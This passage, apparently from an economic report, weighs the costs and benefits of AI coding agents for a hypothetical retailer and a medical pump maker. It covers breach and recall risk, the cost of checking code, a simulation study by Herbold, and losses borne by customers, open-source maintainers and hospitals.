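The retailer's result depends most on how much AI-written code adds to the chance of a breach. If it adds nothing, the retailer gains $271,000 a year. If it adds six percentage points instead of three, the retailer loses $29,000. No study has measured this effect for an ordinary firm, and AI could even lower the chance of a breach if the retailer also uses it to find old flaws.

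The cost of a breach is almost as uncertain. Herbold uses $48,000 for a simple web application, about a hundredth of IBM's figure. Using Herbold's figure would reduce the retailer's expected loss from $150,000 to less than $1,500. But it is a median for small and medium-sized businesses, which is too low for calculating an expected loss because it ignores how expensive the worst breaches are. IBM's average includes them, but it comes from 602 breached organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026). Many of these were probably much larger than a firm with 25 developers, so the right figure for the retailer may well lie between the two.

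The retailer can reduce the risk by checking more. Spending another 1% of working time on checking costs $44,000, which is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a $5 million breach by at least 0.9 percentage points. But if checking took 8% of working time instead of 5% and prevented no additional breaches, the retailer would make a small loss.

The pump maker loses money mainly because agents save it so little time. It would break even if it saved 5% of its time. At 10%, which would probably require agents to help with the certification work, it would gain $220,000 a year. Recalls matter little here only because the table assumes that certification catches nearly all of the agents' mistakes. Each percentage point added to the yearly chance of a recall would cost $70,000.

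Herbold made this comparison in much more detail, simulating software teams over two years in 432 scenarios. Teams with agents were cheaper than all-human teams in 71.6% of the scenarios that human teams could handle. That share rose to 98.8% with the most capable agents and fell to 44.4% with weak, expensive ones. The cheapest teams spent an average of 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs, so the saving depended on paying for a lot of automated checking.

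The cost of a released bug had the largest effect in Herbold's simulation. Replacing the bug costs of a simple web application with those of a safety-critical system made each feature about 73 times as expensive. In the table above, by contrast, incidents are the pump maker's smallest cost. The difference is partly because the simulation leaves out certification work and counts the cost of every released security bug as if attackers had exploited it, although they ignore most flaws. A firm that expects few successful attacks should therefore give less weight to incidents than the simulation does, and more to the work of preventing them.

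### Losses outside the firm

The retailer's gain of $121,000 leaves out everyone else's losses. Assume that a breach costs the retailer's customers $10 million in fraud and wasted time, twice what it costs the retailer. If open-source maintainers also spend ten hours a week sorting through reports and proposed changes from the retailer's agents, that time is worth $44,000 a year at the same hourly rate as before.

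| | Result per year |
|---|---|
| Retailer | +$121,000 |
| Customers | −$300,000 |
| Open-source maintainers | −$44,000 |
| **Everyone together** | **−$223,000** |

Costs offset 82% of the gains for the retailer and 134% for society as a whole, so the retailer's net gain comes with a net loss for society. The total would turn positive if customers valued the new features at over $223,000 a year more than they pay for them. Useful fixes from the agents could also make up for some of the maintainers' time.

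Counting extra revenue as a gain can also overstate the benefit to society. If the $990,000 in DORA's sample came from customers who would otherwise have bought from a competitor, the competitor would lose sales. Society would gain only to the extent that those customers got something better.

For the pump maker, the gap between private and total losses could be even wider. Herbold prices a security bug in a safety-critical system at $120 million, the estimated cost to Britain's National Health Service of the 2017 WannaCry attack. The attack exploited a software flaw and forced hospitals to cancel 19,000 appointments. The health service bore that cost, not the company that wrote the software. If AI-written code added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a comparable attack through the pumps, hospitals would face an expected loss of $120,000 a year on top of the pump maker's own $44,000.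 If AI saved the pump maker 10% of its working time instead of 4%, the firm and the hospitals together would still gain $100,000.

Making firms pay for such losses would change their decisions as well as their accounts. If the retailer had to compensate its customers in full, each breach would cost it $15 million, and its $121,000 gain would become a $179,000 loss. It would also have more reason to check code, because spending another 1% of working time on checks would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a breach by 0.3 percentage points, rather than the 0.9 points needed without full compensation.
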